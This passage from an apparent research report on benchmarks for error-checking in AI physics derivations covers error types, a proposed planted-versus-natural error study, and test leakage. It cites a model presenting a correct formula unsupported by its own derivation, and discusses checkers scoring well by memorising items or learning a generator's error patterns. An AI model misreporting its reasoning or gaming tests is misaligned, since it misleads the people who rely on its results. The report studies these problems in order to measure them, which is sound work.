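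Claude Opus 5 sorted the wrong answers by cause. In a conceptual error, the model applies the wrong physics. In what Liu and colleagues call a strong-prior error, the model follows a familiar textbook result or convention instead of the problem's definitions or its own derivation. The last two rows of the table combine each cause's share of the wrong answers with the models' accuracy.

| | Stronger half of models | Weaker half |
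|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5% | 33% |
| Conceptual errors, share of wrong answers | 23% | 47% |
| Strong-prior errors, share of wrong answers | 23% | 13% |
| Conceptual errors, share of all answers | 1.2% | 15% |
| Strong-prior errors, share of all answers | 1.2% | 4.4% |

Conceptual errors are about 13 times rarer in the stronger models, but strong-prior errors are only about 4 times rarer. Substituting a familiar result therefore seems to be the more persistent error.

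Neither category is the same as a disguised error. In one strong-prior case, Kimi K3 correctly derived a conserved charge in the normalization that the problem specified, then rescaled it to the usual textbook normalization. That answers the wrong question, but no validity condition fails. A formula used outside the regime where it holds could fall into either category, depending on how familiar it was. The two categories together make up a little over 2% of the stronger models' answers, which is a rough upper limit on how often disguised errors spoiled the result.

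Some errors leave the final answer correct. Averaged over all 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers came with a derivation that didn't support them, though the rate was close to zero for several of the strongest models. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the central charge c of a pair of fields, which depends on a parameter λ, it wrote an expression that simplifies to c = 2 for every λ. It then mentioned "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave the correct formula, c = 1 − 3(2λ − 1)², which is never greater than 1. The 7.2% is uncertain because Opus 5 also made these judgments, and it agreed with human experts on only 73% of a sample of 60.

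Research projects produce many more failures. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) turned 56 projects that physicists had carried out themselves into tasks for AI agents. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27.4% of its attempts. Physicists also read 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and labelled the causes of 143 recorded failures, often with more than one label each. In 48% of the failures, the agent hadn't reasoned rigorously enough, and in 34% it lacked an expert's sense of what mattered. Wrong calculations and missing knowledge were not the main problem.

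One typical lapse in rigour was circular checking, in which the agent validated its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. The 48% also includes overlooked edge cases, and You et al. don't say how many failures involved circular checking.

One of their tasks shows how circular checking could hide a disguised error. The agent has to find the laser setting at which a chain of atoms changes from a disordered to an ordered state. Neighbouring atoms repel each other when both are excited. If this repulsion is much stronger than the laser's drive, physicists can use a simplified model that forbids neighbours from being excited together. Here the repulsion is too weak for the simplest version of this model, so the calculation needs the next-order correction. An agent that used the simplest version anyway could simulate increasingly long chains and find that the results agreed,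 because every simulation would contain the same error.

Nobody has counted how many of these failures began with a standard move used where its condition didn't hold. Schwartz's factorization formula is one clear case from a real project. Such errors are already rare in the best models on self-contained problems. They are probably more common on research tasks, though nobody has measured this yet.

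### A study that would settle it

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) takes a sensible approach to a similar problem, judging how models reason about software vulnerabilities. It first confirms that its error categories occur in real model outputs, then plants errors from those categories to test the judge, and finally applies the judge to real outputs. Because the real outputs have no labels, the last step can't show which errors the judge misses. In physics, certificates can supply those labels.

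The study would start by collecting natural errors. Several models would write derivations for problems with certified answers. Physicists would read the derivations that reach a wrong result, mark the first wrong step in each, and keep those where that step is a standard move whose condition fails. They should also read a random sample of the derivations that reach the right result, to find errors like the one about the central charge.

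Real errors for the test set should come from a source other than the kind of checker being tested. *To Err Is Human* (2025), for example, used a model to look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, and the model flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. A test set built from such a list would leave out the kinds of errors that model tends to miss.

If 1% of derivations contain a suitable error and 5% reach a wrong result, collecting 100 natural errors requires 10,000 derivations and 500 expert readings. This costs roughly $60,000 at the rates used earlier in this report, which are about $2.30 per derivation and 45 minutes at $100 an hour per reading. That is close to the price of the cheaper version of the test set. Harder problems would yield more errors per derivation, but each derivation would take longer to read.

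Next, each natural error needs a planted partner with the same type of move, because detection rates vary widely by type. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models caught 70–94% of planted contradictions but only 30–68% of planted omissions, so two sets with different mixes of types would give different scores even if planting itself made no difference. The partners should also be similar in length, in the position of the error and in its effect on the result. The planted error should go into a correct derivation by the model that made the natural error, so that writing style doesn't distinguish the two sets. The person who plants it should know the type of move but not see the natural error, to avoid copying it.

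Each natural error also needs a matching sound derivation, which a physicist can write by repairing the flawed one or by changing the problem so that the move becomes valid.

The main result would be the correlation between checkers' net scores on the planted and real sets. Estimating it precisely takes many checkers. With 10 checkers, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.95, and with 20 it is 0.55 to 0.92. Sampling noise also lowers the observed correlation. Suppose the checkers' true detection rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and each set has 100 errors. Even if both sets measured exactly the same ability, the observed correlation between detection rates would be only about 0.8. Including very weak models would raise the correlation, but mostly because good models beat bad ones on both sets, so the strongest checkers need a separate comparison.

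One can also compare each planted error with its natural partner. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) judges how closely planted bugs resemble real ones partly by whether the same tests catch both. One of its measures is the Ochiai coefficient. For derivations, this would be the number of checkers that catch both errors, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers that catch each. Suppose 6 of 12 checkers catch a natural error, 8 catch its planted partner and 5 catch both. The coefficient is then 5/√48 = 0.72. If detections of the two errors were independent, 4 checkers would catch both on average, for a coefficient of 0.58. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, but the average over 100 pairs would be informative.

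The rankings could agree even if the detection rates did not. If every checker caught 80% of the planted errors and 50% of the natural ones, the set would still be suitable for choosing a checker. But a physicist who used it to estimate what share of natural errors a checker would miss would expect 20% when the true figure was 50%. If the rankings disagreed for only one type of move, it would be sensible to rewrite those items and test them again.

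### Leakage and training on the test

A planted error is easier to find if the checker has memorized the original text. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect FLAWS, because the models' training data may include the unaltered papers. Natural errors in new derivations don't have this problem, so memorization alone could make planted errors look easier to find than natural ones.

An item writer can take a sound published derivation and change it without introducing an error, for example by reordering independent steps or using an equivalent formula. If a checker raises more false alarms on the changed version than on the original, it is probably comparing the text with its memory of the original.

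After release, a model may also train on the items and their labels. If the organizers assign pairs to the public and secret parts at random, models that trained on the public part should score higher on it than on the secret part. But with 100 pairs in each part and scores around 50%, the difference must reach about 14 points to be unlikely by chance. Scores from models released before the benchmark can show whether the public part happened to be easier.

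Deliberate training on planted errors is harder to judge, since it can produce real improvement. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a critic trained with inserted bugs caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. An ordinary prompted ChatGPT model also beat the reviewers, so familiarity with inserted bugs can't fully explain the critic's advantage over them.

In other cases the improvement is less convincing. Ospanov and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on their machine-made errors, and its agreement with the correct marks rose from 0.02 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. But the test errors came from the same generator as the training errors. Training also reduced the model's average overmarking from 3.2 points out of 7 to 0.3, so much of the gain may have come from stricter marking. The model's agreement hardly changed when it had no reference solution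 to compare with, and a derivation checker wouldn't have one.

A checker can also learn the patterns in a generator's errors. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained on 20,000 planted errors in logic problems and had to rebalance them because the mistakes its templates produced most easily were too common. In a physics set, a checker could learn to recognize planted errors by the slope of the wave function at the walls, as in the box example.

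Developers can test for this by training on one writer's errors and testing on another's, or by training on six types of move and testing on the seventh. The experiment by Ran and colleagues in the previous section gives some reason for optimism, because rewarding correct validity judgments also helped on formulas outside the training set. But those formulas came from the same designers as the training set, so the natural errors from the validation study would be a better final test, as long as the developers never train on them.
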